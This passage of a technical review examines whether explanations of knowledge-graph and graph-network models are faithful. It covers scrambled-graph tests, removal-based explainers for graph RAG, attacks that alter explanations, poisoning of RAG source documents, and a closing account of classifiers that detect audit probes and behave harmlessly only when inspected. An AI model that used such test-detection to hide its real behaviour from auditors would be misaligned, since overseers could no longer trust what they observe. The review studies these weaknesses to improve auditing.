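The abstract describes scrambled graphs that maintain the original graph's performance. This is accurate for OpenBookQA, where no change to the graph made a noticeable difference. On CommonsenseQA, all four simple methods eliminated the benefit of having a graph, and only the policy preserved some of it, about half for each model. Several of the CommonsenseQA figures for the simple methods agree to two decimal places, which is odd for averages over three runs.

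On CommonsenseQA, the policy's graph is as implausible to people as the one from relation replacement, with scores of 0.32 and 0.33 for RN, but the models do two to three points better with it. Relations evidently matter to the models, though apparently for some reason other than their meaning.

The policy's reward depended on the true answers, so it may have found edits that push the model towards correct answers in general, which would explain part of the preserved benefit. Raman and colleagues similarly observe that ConceptNet contains mistaken relations, which an altered graph sometimes corrects by accident.

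An attack on an explanation, as defined earlier, leaves the individual prediction unchanged, but these figures are all overall accuracies. A model can have the same accuracy with two different graphs while getting different questions right. The table therefore shows that someone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed little on OpenBookQA, but not how many answers changed.

### Recommendations on a scrambled graph

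For recommendation, Raman and colleagues tested KGCN and RippleNet on music data from Last.FM and film ratings from MovieLens-20M. They used only 20% of the training data for Last.FM and 40% for MovieLens, because a graph should help most when little is known about users' tastes. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores an item the user engaged with above one the user did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

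| Graph at test time | Last.FM, KGCN | Last.FM, RippleNet | MovieLens, KGCN | MovieLens, RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.75 | 50.75 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| Original | 55.99 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relations swapped | 55.98 | 56.23 | 96.62 | 97.46 |
| Relations replaced | 55.98 | 56.22 | 96.50 | 97.45 |
| Edges rewired | 55.98 | 53.74 | 96.24 | 93.42 |
| Edges deleted | 50.96 | 45.98 | 90.36 | 90.22 |
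| Relations replaced by the policy | 56.04 | 56.28 | 96.53 | 97.25 |

The pattern is clearer for recommendation than for question answering. Without edges, both recommenders match or underperform a model with no graph. Neither depends much on what the relations are. RippleNet also depends on which entities the edges connect, while KGCN hardly does. Raman and colleagues confirmed this by giving every entity random neighbours, which lowered RippleNet's score on MovieLens to 92.11 and left KGCN's at 96.21.

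These results rule out some explanations more firmly than others. "We recommended this film because it has the same director as one you liked" attributes the recommendation to a connection between the films and to the kind of connection. For RippleNet, the connection might matter, but specifying its kind adds nothing, because the model performs as well when an absurd relation replaces "director" in the graph. For KGCN, both parts of the explanation are doubtful.

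### How readers rated the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked whether people could make sense of the explanations. They took 30 questions from each question set that MHGRN had answered correctly, and for every possible answer they retrieved the path with the most attention. Three people judged whether each path was readable, meaning that it made sense, and usable, meaning that it was relevant to the question and answer. Scores run from 0 to 1:

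| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readable | CommonsenseQA, usable | OpenBookQA, readable | OpenBookQA, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Altered by the policy | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The explanations were poor even with the original graph, where raters judged only about one path in ten relevant. On CommonsenseQA, paths from the altered graph scored slightly higher. Altering the graph clearly lowered only the readability of the OpenBookQA paths. In James's case, the altered path was (print, does not desire, handwritten), which the raters judged neither relevant nor readable.

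The study was small, and its raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). It may also make the paths look worse than they are, because the raters saw a path for every possible answer, and most of those answers were wrong. A sensible chain of facts is unlikely to lead from a question to a wrong answer.

In any case the ratings concern plausibility, not faithfulness. They suggest that attention paths often fail even as reassurance.

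### What the unchanged scores imply

Raman and colleagues conclude that the models do not use graphs in a human-like way, and they leave open what the models do instead. Their conclusion is well supported for recommendation, where replacing every relation barely reduced performance. It needs more care for question answering, because a model may keep its accuracy on a scrambled graph simply because it barely uses the graph, rather than because it misreads it.

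The text encoder alone answers 53% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and adding the graph raises that to about 57%. The graph was therefore probably unnecessary for the great majority of correct answers, even though the attention weights highlight a path through it for every one.

On OpenBookQA, the original graph seems to add five or six points of accuracy, but the models keep nearly all of that gain when almost every edge is removed, so the removed facts can't be responsible for what remains. Raman and colleagues also replaced the whole graph embedding with zeros, so that the classifier received nothing from the graph encoder. Accuracy was 64.8% for RN and 66.4% for MHGRN, still well above the text-only 62%. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit therefore remains without any graph input. Perhaps training alongside a graph encoder improves the text encoder, or perhaps the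 text-only model scored a little low by chance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, tested similar models with a larger text encoder, RoBERTa-large. On OpenBookQA, their text-only model scored 64.8% with a spread of 2.4 points between runs, and the graph-based model MHGRN scored 66.9% with a spread of 1.2. That 2.1-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance variation between runs. On CommonsenseQA, two of the six older graph encoders in their comparison did slightly worse than using no graph.

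Wang and colleagues also offer the best available suggestion of what a graph encoder might be computing. They retrained three question-answering models, including MHGRN, with a technique that removes weights a model can do without. Accuracy did not fall, even though the layers that process the initial embeddings of the graph's concepts shrank to almost nothing. A model uses these embeddings to distinguish concepts such as "print" and "classroom". The weights that process edge types were much harder to remove.

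So they built a far cruder model. It counts how often each type of edge occurs, where a type consists of the relation and whether each end belongs to the question or to the answer, and passes the counts to a small network. On their CommonsenseQA test questions the results were:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Text only | 68.69% |
| MHGRN | 71.11% |
| QA-GNN, the best earlier model | 73.41% |
| Edge counts, paths of up to two edges | 74.13% |
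| A refined counter with about 3,000 adjustable weights | 74.48% |

A model that counts edges would treat "print is an antonym of handwritten" as interchangeable with any other antonym edge between a question concept and an answer concept. If MHGRN works like this, a path that names particular concepts misrepresents its reasoning, even though the path is in the graph and received the most attention.

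This fits the CommonsenseQA results, because a counter would lose accuracy when relations change but might do fairly well if a policy found new relations that preserved the useful counts. It doesn't fit the OpenBookQA results, where the models still worked with almost no edges to count. A counter that matches MHGRN's accuracy may also use a different method. Wang and colleagues retrained their pruned models, so their results show that a model can work without concept embeddings, but not whether the original models relied on them.

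Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested in *KG4RecEval* whether knowledge graphs help recommenders at all. They altered the graphs of ten recommenders on four datasets of films, books and music. In one test, they replaced each graph with a record of which users had chosen which items, which the models already had. On the film data, six of the ten models did as well as or better than with the original graph under at least one version of this test. On Amazon book reviews, eight of the ten did better. When they randomized facts in the graph instead, only KGIN got steadily worse as the share of false facts grew. The other models kept between 87% and 102% of their original scores.

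These results look like Raman and colleagues', but Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained each model afresh on the altered graph, which let it learn to ignore nonsense in a way that a frozen model cannot. Their findings therefore support the view that the graph often adds little, but are weaker evidence of how a model trained on a good graph uses it. RippleNet, for example, performed much worse when Raman and colleagues deleted its graph's edges, but lost only about 5% of its score on films when Zhang and colleagues trained it with no real graph.

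### Explanations that remove parts of the graph

Newer systems often have no separate graph encoder. In graph-based retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant facts in a knowledge graph and adds them as text to a language model's prompt. Two recent methods explain the model's answers by removing parts of the graph and asking the question again.

Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, apply this to medical exam questions. They had a language model extract a graph of about 53,000 entities and 133,000 edges from medical articles. Their system then works as follows:

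1. It finds the entities that the question mentions and the shortest path between them in the graph.
2. It rewrites the path as a short paragraph, which helps to find further text and goes into the prompt.
3. After the model has answered, it removes one entity, one edge or one whole triple from the path at a time and repeats the question.
4. It names the element whose removal changed the answer most often, along with the article it came from.

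Balanos and colleagues' worked example is an exam question about a baby whose kidneys never formed, which led to too little amniotic fluid and, in turn, underdeveloped lungs. The model had to choose whether doctors would classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path included "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn", and the model chose "an association". When the researchers removed that entity, the model switched to "a sequence". The system therefore told the user that persistent pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question.

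The right answer is "a sequence" (doctors call this one the Potter sequence), so the entity that the system singled out led the model toward a wrong answer. Calling that entity "most important" is a fair description of what the answer depended on, but a user who took it to mean "best evidence" would mistake the cause of the error for support.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, measure influence more finely, on questions about stories and trivia. Write $a_0$ for the original answer and $a_p$ for the answer after removing component $p$. The importance of $p$ is the distance between the two answers' meanings, as an embedding model estimates it:

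$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p), \qquad \text{Imp}_{\text{norm}}(p) = \frac{\text{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'} \text{Imp}(p')}.$$

Before doing this, they merge duplicate entities such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson", because otherwise the model could still get from one the information it lost with the other. They give the language model only the graph, not the source text. They also set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that answers don't vary for unrelated reasons.

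Both methods improve on attention because they measure how removing a fact affects the answer, whereas attention only reports a weight inside the model. If a model ignores the graph, removing a fact changes nothing, and $\text{Imp}(p)$ is close to zero. The methods also need no access to the model's internals, so they work with commercial language models whose internals are not public. By the definition used so far, they are input-output explanations of the better kind, which alters the inputs.

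The second formula loses some of this advantage because it divides by the largest importance. The top component therefore scores 1 whether its removal reversed the answer or changed a word. Like attention weights, which must add up to 1, the normalised scores always mark some component as important. Balanos and colleagues report a similar comparison for 128 questions from one medical exam set, in which removing triples had the greatest effect in 57 questions, removing entities in 41 and removing edges in 30. These counts add up to 128, so the table has no category for questions where no removal changed the answer, which would be the first ones to examine.

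The evaluation of XGRAG also doesn't establish that its explanations are faithful. Li and colleagues compared the explanations with the graph components whose wording was closest to the model's answer. By this standard, XGRAG scored 0.62 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, while an older method that removes words from text scored 0.54. But a component can resemble an answer that the model produced from memory, and a method that correctly reported that the component had no influence would then lose points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the standard may introduce biases and suggest human annotation as an improvement, though human annotators would also be judging plausibility.

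An example from the XGRAG paper shows the problem. The question was what Della's present for Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". The model answered "Gold watch", and XGRAG ranked "Della" first and "Gold Watch" second. "Gold Watch" matches the model's answer and may well have caused it, but the answer is wrong, because Della buys a platinum chain for a gold watch that Jim already owns.

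### What removal cannot detect

A language model can often answer a question from memory, without the knowledge graph. *GRACE* (2026) gives the example of a model that associates France with the euro and also receives a path from Paris to France to the euro. If someone removes the path, the model still answers "the euro". This could mean that the path had no influence, or that the model used it and fell back on memory once it was gone. Similarly, when two paths support the same answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that, in practice, a model can fill gaps in retrieval from memory so smoothly that the retrieval failure looks like a success.

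A changed answer can be ambiguous too. *GRACE* tested a way of organising graph facts by their relevance to the question. It helped when the graph still supported an answer, but lowered accuracy when the crucial path was removed, because the remaining facts still looked relevant but didn't support an answer. So after a removal, a model may be reacting to the remaining facts as much as to the missing one.

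Some recent systems also seem to gain little from their graphs. In *PAGE-RAG* (2026), which answers questions about long documents, removing text retrieval cut accuracy from 90.1% to 58.2%. Removing the graph's paths and structural hints cut it only to 87.9%, although the loss was twice as large on questions for which the system had chosen to use paths. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which answers matched the reference wording equally well with and without graph retrieval, but had traceable evidence only with it. The graph in such a system may be worth keeping for that evidence, but it would be wrong to present it as the source of the answers.

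RippleNet lost seven points on MovieLens when its edges were removed, but almost nothing when every relation was replaced with an absurd one. An explanation method that only removes edges would correctly identify them as important, but a reader would naturally assume that the meaning of a relation such as "directed by" mattered too. Testing that assumption requires changing the relation while leaving the edge in place. A language model processes relations as words, so it is probably more sensitive to their meaning than RippleNet, but this is a guess that has yet to be tested.

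As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of KGRAG-Ex or XGRAG on a tampered graph. XGRAG does replace some entity names with synonyms, but this is nearly the opposite of scrambling because it changes the wording and keeps the meaning. For future work, Balanos and colleagues propose adding edges, reversing edges and inserting nonexistent entities.

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes attacks on the documents from which a program builds its graph. One attack steered the answers to chosen questions with a success rate above 93%, and another cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the text. These figures measure the effect on answers, not on explanations. A removal method might help here, because if a planted fact caused the wrong answer, removing it should change the answer back. KGRAG-Ex would also name the article the fact came from. But the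 method doesn't check whether facts are true, so the user would see the planted fact presented as the most important one, with a source attached.

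## Small changes to a graph that change its explanation

Raman and colleagues altered every fact in a graph at once and measured how well the models still performed. Other researchers alter as few as two edges, keep the prediction the same, and check whether the explanation changes. They have mostly worked with ordinary graphs rather than knowledge graphs. The best experiment on knowledge graphs instead removes the fact that supposedly explains a prediction and tests whether the prediction fails. Its results are more favorable to explanations.

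### Explaining a prediction with a few edges

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for every node in a graph and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. After two rounds, a node's numbers reflect everything within two steps of it. The network uses these numbers to label a node ("malicious user") or the whole graph ("this molecule causes mutations").

The usual explanation is an explanatory subgraph, a small set of edges that supposedly did most to produce the label. GNNExplainer, one of the first programs of this kind, finds it as follows:

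1. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. Together these weights form a mask $M$.
2. It runs the network $f$ on the weighted graph $G_M$ and calculates a loss, which adds a penalty $C$ for large masks to a measure $\ell$ of how badly the output fits the label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \ell\bigl(f(G_M), y\bigr) + C(M).$$

3. It adjusts the mask step by step to lower the loss, using gradients.
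4. It reports the $k$ edges with the largest weights.

PGExplainer and GSAT, two later programs, minimise similar losses. All three programs use gradients, so they are not input-output explanations in the sense used so far, but they share a weakness with those explanations. The loss is low for any small subgraph that produces the right label. If two subgraphs each do so, the program may report either, much as "window" and "road" both fitted the warehouses.

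Explanations take a different form in link prediction, also called graph completion. For a query such as (Miyuki Sawashiro, nationality, ?), a link predictor ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The explanation is one or more facts from the predictor's training graph, such as Sawashiro's place of birth. The standard test is to delete those facts, retrain the predictor and see how far the answer falls in the ranking.

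### Correct labels with different explanations

Suppose a model labels a social-media account as malicious, and the explanation points to its links with other malicious accounts. Li and colleagues, in their study of fragile explanations, imagine an attacker who connects the account to some carefully chosen normal users. The label stays the same, but the explanation may now point to those users, so a moderator might flag them too.

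Their attacker knows which loss the explainer minimises and sees the edges it reports, but doesn't know the explainer's internal parameters or training details. (The attack has to evaluate that loss, which includes the network's output on altered graphs, so the attacker presumably also needs some way to run the network.) The attacker may add and delete edges under four conditions:

- The edges in the original explanation must stay in the graph, because deleting them would be a trivial way to succeed.
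- The total number of changes must stay within a budget.
- The distribution of edges per node must remain almost the same.
- The network must still give the correct label.

If $E_S$ is the original set of explanatory edges and $\tilde{E}_S$ is the new one, the attacker tries to maximise the share of the original edges that drop out:

$$\frac{|E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S|}{|E_S|}.$$

Finding the best changes is NP-hard (no efficient exact method is known), so Li and colleagues approximate them. Their stronger attack simulates how the explainer learns its mask and searches for changes that would give the original explanatory edges low weights. It then tries each way of dividing the budget between additions and deletions.

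They tested it on three artificial datasets and three real ones: a graph of products that Amazon customers buy together, a collection of molecules called MUTAG, and a collection of Reddit discussion threads. These are the shares of explanatory edges that dropped out for two explainers on the real data:

| Explainer and data | Edges changed | Random changes | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Amazon products | 10 | 21% | 42% |
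| GNNExplainer, molecules | 2 | 35% | 65% |
| GNNExplainer, Reddit threads | 2 | 33% | 48% |
| GSAT, Amazon products | 10 | 12% | 32% |
| GSAT, molecules | 2 | 26% | 70% |
| GSAT, Reddit threads | 2 | 27% | 57% |

An attack on a molecule took about four seconds on a laptop. The altered graphs also misled four explainers of other kinds, which the attack was not designed to fool. On the molecules, 34.5% to 53.5% of the edges in those explainers' original explanations dropped out of the new ones, compared with 11% to 18% after random changes.

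Even two random edits to a molecule replaced a quarter to a third of the explanation, so these explainers are unstable without an attack. Some of that instability may not come from the edits, because GSAT learns its mask with some randomness and could explain the same graph differently on a second run. The comparison doesn't include repeated runs on an unchanged graph, which would show how much of the instability is due to this randomness.

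A different explanation is also not necessarily worse. The altered graph is a new input, and the network may actually rely on an added edge. If several subgraphs of the original graph could each produce the label, both explanations might be acceptable descriptions of what is enough to produce it. The percentages measure how much the explanation changed, but judging whether it became wrong requires a separate standard.

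### Attacks on graphs with a known answer

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) tried to provide that standard with artificial graphs in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*. A generator plants small patterns, shaped like a house or a circle, that determine the nodes' labels, so the researchers know which edges an explanation should contain. They score an explanation by dividing the number of edges it shares with the planted pattern by the number of edges that appear in either.

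Their attack, GXAttack, assumes full knowledge of the graph, the network and the explainer. It may add or delete up to 15 edges, or 10 on the smallest dataset. Instead of testing combinations, it gives every pair of nodes a probability of having its edge flipped, meaning added if absent and deleted if present. It then uses gradients to raise

$$\sum_c p(c \mid G)\,\ln p(c \mid \hat{G}) \;+\; \beta\,\bigl(1 - \cos(M, \hat{M})\bigr),$$

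where $\hat{G}$ is the altered graph and $\hat{M}$ its mask. The first term is highest when the network gives both graphs the same class probabilities, and the second grows as the masks diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Finally, the program draws actual flips from the probabilities.

PGExplainer was the target. On a dataset of about 300 nodes where the attack did the most damage, the averages were:

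| Change to the graph | Edges changed | Explanation accuracy | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.641 | n/a |
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% |
| Random flips | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% |
| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% |

On all seven datasets, GXAttack lowered accuracy by 0.088 to 0.267 with about three to seven changes. The attack also transferred to other explainers. For example, GNNExplainer's accuracy on the same 300-node data fell from 0.711 to 0.397.

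These numbers are better evidence of damage than a count of replaced edges, but they are still limited. The labels hardly changed, yet the probability that the network gave to its original label moved by 14 percentage points on average in the GXAttack row, compared with about one point for random flips. The network was evidently responding to the changes, so a change in the explanation is not by itself a fault. GXAttack is also allowed to delete edges from the planted pattern, and an explainer cannot report a deleted edge.

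The random flips changed the mask more than GXAttack did (cosine similarity to the original was 0.945, compared with 0.975) but barely reduced the explanation's accuracy. The size of the change in an explanation is therefore not a reliable measure of how much worse it gets.

The planted pattern is itself a problematic standard because it explains why a node has its true label, and the network may have reached its prediction in another way. Li, Geisler and colleagues found that explanations were about as accurate for nodes the network got wrong as for nodes it got right. If accuracy measured how well an explanation describes the network, it would probably be lower for the nodes the network got wrong. It may instead measure how well the explainer recovers the pattern in the data.

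### Hiding the edges that changed a prediction

An older attack is a firmer test of faithfulness, because it changes the prediction and the attacker knows what caused the change. *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2021) begins by testing whether GNNExplainer could help an inspector catch an attack. The test used an existing attack, Nettack, which adds fake edges to a node to change its label. GNNExplainer often ranked the fake edges near the top, which makes sense if they caused the new label.

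GEAttack tries to change a target node's predicted label to one the attacker has chosen while keeping the fake edges out of the explanation. The attacker has full access to the network and the explainer. To choose each new edge, the program simulates several steps of GNNExplainer's search, then adds the edge that best balances pushing the network towards the chosen label against receiving a low weight in GNNExplainer's mask. It may add as many edges as the target node already has, so a node with three neighbours may get three more. This can double the node's neighbours while changing little of the graph as a whole.

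Fan and colleagues used three ordinary graphs called Citeseer, Cora and ACM, with 40 target nodes in each, and counted only nodes that a simpler attack had already managed to fool. GEAttack produced the chosen label every time. The next table gives a ranking score, NDCG, on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means that the fake edges appeared nearer the top of the explanation:

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | ACM |
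|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 38.5 | 36.5 | 46.9 |
| Gradient attack (FGA-T) | 46.6 | 43.4 | 38.2 |
| Random edges | 39.2 | 34.2 | 36.7 |
| GEAttack | 36.1 | 35.6 | 24.4 |

The improvement over Nettack is large on ACM, small on Citeseer and negligible on Cora. Random edges are also hard to spot, but they produced the chosen label in only 54% to 64% of cases, so many of them had little effect for an explainer to find.

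A low score for GEAttack is more damaging because its edges did change the label, so an explanation that leaves them out misses something the output depends on. But the attack has limits, because an edge that strongly affects the output is hard to hide from a program that searches for such edges. When Fan and colleagues put more weight on hiding the edges, the success rate on Cora eventually fell to 95%.

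### From ordinary graphs to knowledge graphs

None of the datasets in these three studies is a knowledge graph. Edges in a knowledge graph can represent many different relations, such as "is a kind of" or "was born in". In the Reddit threads, an edge means only that two users interacted, and in the Amazon graph, only that customers bought two products together. The studies therefore didn't test whether explanations drawn from knowledge graphs are equally fragile, and concluding that they are is an inference.

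This is reasonable where the model reads the graph and the explainer learns a mask, because the same procedure would be open to the same manipulation. But Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025), in *RAW-Explainer*, note that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer do not handle different types of relation and need substantial changes before they can explain link prediction.

In a knowledge graph, attackers could also change the relation on an edge and leave the edge in place, which the attacks above never do. But their changes would be somewhat easier to detect, because a fact has a meaning that an inspector can check. The triple (Tokyo, is a nutrient in, cheese) might pass a test that only counts edges per node, but it would fail a check against an ontology with a rule that nutrients are substances. A careful attacker would have to add facts that are false but believable.

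Li and colleagues tried two defences on their ordinary graphs, with little success. The altered graphs all scored above 0.95 on two standard measures of graph similarity, so an inspector could not easily pick them out. Keeping the explainer's loss secret reduced the damage, but an attacker who guessed it still displaced between 42.5% and 49% of the explanatory edges for molecules. Li and colleagues also point out that existing methods for proving a graph network robust deal with its label, whereas an explanation is a mask of edge weights. They leave a provably robust explainer to future work.

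### Removing the fact that explains a link

Betz and colleagues worked with actual knowledge graphs and used explanations as a means of attack. Their attacker can read and edit the training graph but has no access to the link predictor, including its scores, its lists of numbers and even its design. The attack works like this:

1. A program called AnyBURL spends 100 seconds searching the training graph for short rules. It gives each rule a confidence, which is the share of the rule's predictions that are correct.
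2. For the prediction under attack, it picks the most confident rule that leads to the same answer.
3. The facts that satisfy the rule's conditions serve as the explanation.
4. The attacker deletes one of those facts, and the researchers retrain the predictor.

For Sawashiro's nationality, the rule was

$$\text{nationality}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{born}(X,Z),\ \text{located}(Z,Y),$$

with a confidence of 0.76. The explanation was that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. This way of reasoning, from an observation back to facts that would account for it, is called abduction.

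Betz and colleagues attacked 100 predictions at a time, chosen because the predictor had ranked the right answer first. They measured the damage with the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the answer's position, so the score starts at 1 and an answer that falls to second place contributes 0.5. They used two standard knowledge graphs, WN18RR, which relates words to one another, and FB15k-237, which holds general facts, and three link predictors called ComplEx, DistMult and ConvE:

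| Before retraining | WN18RR, ComplEx | WN18RR, DistMult | WN18RR, ConvE | FB15k-237, ComplEx | FB15k-237, DistMult | FB15k-237, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.821 |
| Delete a random neighbouring fact | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| Delete the fact found by a rule | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.175 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
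| Best attack with access to the model | 0.272 | 0.237 | 0.174 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 |

On WN18RR, deleting the fact the rule selected ruined most of the predictions, while deleting another fact about the same entities did little harm. The predictions therefore depended on those particular facts, which is part of what makes an explanation faithful. The method found these facts without access to the model's internals, and it used the model's outputs only to know which predictions to attack. Methods with full access to the internals did barely any better.

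This is a counterexample to the view that explanations which ignore a model's internals are always empty. The warehouse argument was that two networks can agree on their outputs and still depend on different things. Here, three predictors with different designs received the same kind of explanation, and it was about equally good for all of them, presumably because they had all learned the strongest regularity in their shared training data. An explanation computed from data can be faithful when the data contains little else for a model to learn.

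The qualification "partly" is still needed because the experiment tested the fact but not the rule. A typical WN18RR explanation was that "breakable" is related to "break" because "break" is related to "breakable", under the rule that this relation runs both ways. Deleting the second fact could spoil the prediction because the model had learned that rule, or because that fact was the strongest tie between the two words. Someone could distinguish these possibilities by adding the relation in one direction between two unconnected words, retraining the model, and checking whether it predicts the other direction.

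The results for FB15k-237 are much weaker. Retraining alone lowered ComplEx's score to 0.853, and deleting the explanatory fact lowered it only slightly more, to 0.817. An earlier scoring method had concealed how small this effect was. Betz and colleagues found that the method lowered ComplEx's score from 1 to 0.756 without any attack or retraining, compared with 0.619 after an attack, so most of the apparent damage came from the scoring.

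They attribute the weak effect to redundancy, which is also a problem for removal methods when two paths support the same answer. The graph also records that Sawashiro lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and rules lead from each of these facts to her nationality. So the small drop proves only that her birthplace was not necessary, not that the explanation was false.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

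A single fact may simply be too short an explanation for Sawashiro's nationality. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* proposes a definition that allows for this. An explanation is a non-empty set of facts $X$ that is as small and as effective as possible, and effectiveness depends on what the user wants to know. Let $R$ be the answer's original rank and $R'$ its rank after retraining, where 1 is best:

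- For a necessary explanation, someone retrains the model without $X$, and effectiveness is $R' - R$, the number of places the answer falls.
- For a sufficient explanation, someone retrains it on $X$ alone, and effectiveness is $R - R'$, which is highest when the answer falls least.

A smaller explanation can be less effective than a larger one. If removing one fact pushes an answer down 15 places and removing two pushes it down 30, neither explanation is better under this definition. Methods restricted to one fact, like that of Betz and colleagues, can find only the first. This restriction matters most when several facts support the same answer, as they do for Sawashiro.

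The sufficient version is hard to apply because an embedding model trained on a handful of facts learns almost nothing. Both versions also involve a model that did not make the original prediction. Retraining shows how the training procedure responds to different data, and the FB15k-237 results show how much the outcome can change even when the data stays the same. This is slightly different from what an auditor needs to know, which is why one particular deployed model gave an answer.

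Kubo and colleagues' method, RAW-Explainer, avoids retraining. It searches for a small subgraph from which a trained graph network can still find the right answer, and they tested it on four knowledge graphs, including WN18RR and FB15k-237. They state that the subgraph has to preserve the true answer, not the answer that the network gave, a choice that other work often leaves unstated. They call this a "phenomenon-focused" explanation, as opposed to a model-focused one.

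The difference is clear when the network is wrong. If it had answered "Korea" for Sawashiro, a phenomenon-focused method would still look for facts that support "Japan". It might return her birth in Tokyo, which would be a good reason to believe she is Japanese but wouldn't explain why the network made the error.

Two other design choices make RAW-Explainer depend less on the network it explains. A tiny subgraph is very different from the graphs the network trained on, so the network's output there may be unreliable. Kubo and colleagues therefore train a second network on graphs with many edges missing, especially edges far from the query, and use it to score candidate subgraphs during the search. They also reward connected subgraphs because people find a chain of facts easier to follow. Both choices are sensible, but the first means that a different network guides the search, and the second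 favours explanations that people find plausible. As a check, they feed the finished subgraph to the original network and see whether it still ranks the true answer highly.

Passing that check does not make an explanation faithful, even if the subgraph is as small as possible. A simple example proves it. Suppose that a network labels a molecule "mutagenic" if it contains a nitro group, a particular cluster of atoms, and "harmless" otherwise. Take a molecule $G$ without one. No part of $G$ contains a nitro group either, so

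$$f(G_S) = f(G) = \text{harmless} \quad \text{for every non-empty } G_S \subseteq G.$$

Any single bond is then a smallest subgraph that preserves the label. That bond is a minimal and sufficient explanation, but it has nothing to do with the absence of a nitro group, on which the label depended. A second network that tests for a different cluster, also absent from $G$, would have exactly the same minimal explanations.

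Deleting parts of $G$ would not expose the problem, because no deletion can create a nitro group. Someone would have to add one and see the label change. For knowledge graphs, the unified definition's category of "latent explanations" could cover such cases. These are facts missing from the graph that a generative model proposes as additions.

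## A discriminatory classifier that hides from LIME and SHAP

GXAttack and GEAttack alter a graph that a model takes as input. A model's owner can instead build a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it, without altering any inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decide by race or gender alone but lead LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, to attribute the decisions to something harmless. Neither method uses a knowledge graph, but both explain a model using only its outputs on a probe set, as does concept induction on inputs and outputs.

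### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

Suppose that a bank's classifier $f$ turns down a loan application $x$. Both methods explain the decision in much the same way:

1. They make many altered copies of the application.
2. They run the classifier on each copy and record the answer.
3. They fit a simple model to those answers, usually a weighted sum of the features.
4. They report each feature's weight in that sum as its importance.

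Write $X'$ for the set of altered copies and $g$ for a candidate simple model. The methods look for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x' \in X'} \bigl[f(x') - g(x')\bigr]^2\, \pi_x(x') \;+\; \Omega(g).$$

The squared term measures the simple model's error on one copy, $\pi_x(x')$ weights that copy, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models. The formula depends on the classifier only through its outputs $f(x')$.

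LIME makes its copies by adding random noise to every feature. A copy counts for less the further it is from the original, with $\pi_x(x') = \exp(-D(x,x')^2/\sigma^2)$ for some distance $D$ and width $\sigma$. The penalty is the number of features with a non-zero weight.

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that Slack and colleagues tested, keeps some features of the original and replaces the others with values from a background set of typical cases. It has no penalty. If there are $M$ features and a copy keeps $k$ of them, its weight is

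$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With seven features, a copy that keeps one or six of them has a weight of 1/7, while a copy that keeps three or four has a weight of only 1/70. These weights make the importances equal to Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff fairly among players. They also guarantee "local accuracy", which means that the importances add up to the difference between the classifier's output for $x$ and its average output for the background set.

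LIME and SHAP both work well on a classifier that uses only race and has not been built to hide it. Only changing race changes its answer, so both methods give race all the weight.

### One rule for real people and another for probes

The altered copies often look nothing like real cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a large house whose price SHAP replaces with one from elsewhere in the data, which can produce a large house at a very low price. When Slack and colleagues plotted real criminal records together with LIME's altered copies, the two groups appeared in visibly different places.

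The attacker in their study wants to put a discriminatory classifier $f$ into use and still pass an inspection. The attacker owns the classifier and has a sample of real records, but doesn't touch the explanation method or the auditor's inputs. The auditor can submit records and see the answers, nothing more. The attacker submits this classifier for inspection:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

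Here $\psi$ is a harmless classifier that ignores the sensitive feature. Records aren't labelled with their origin, so a third program, the detector, predicts which rule applies. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this to "dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes only during the test.

### Results on three datasets

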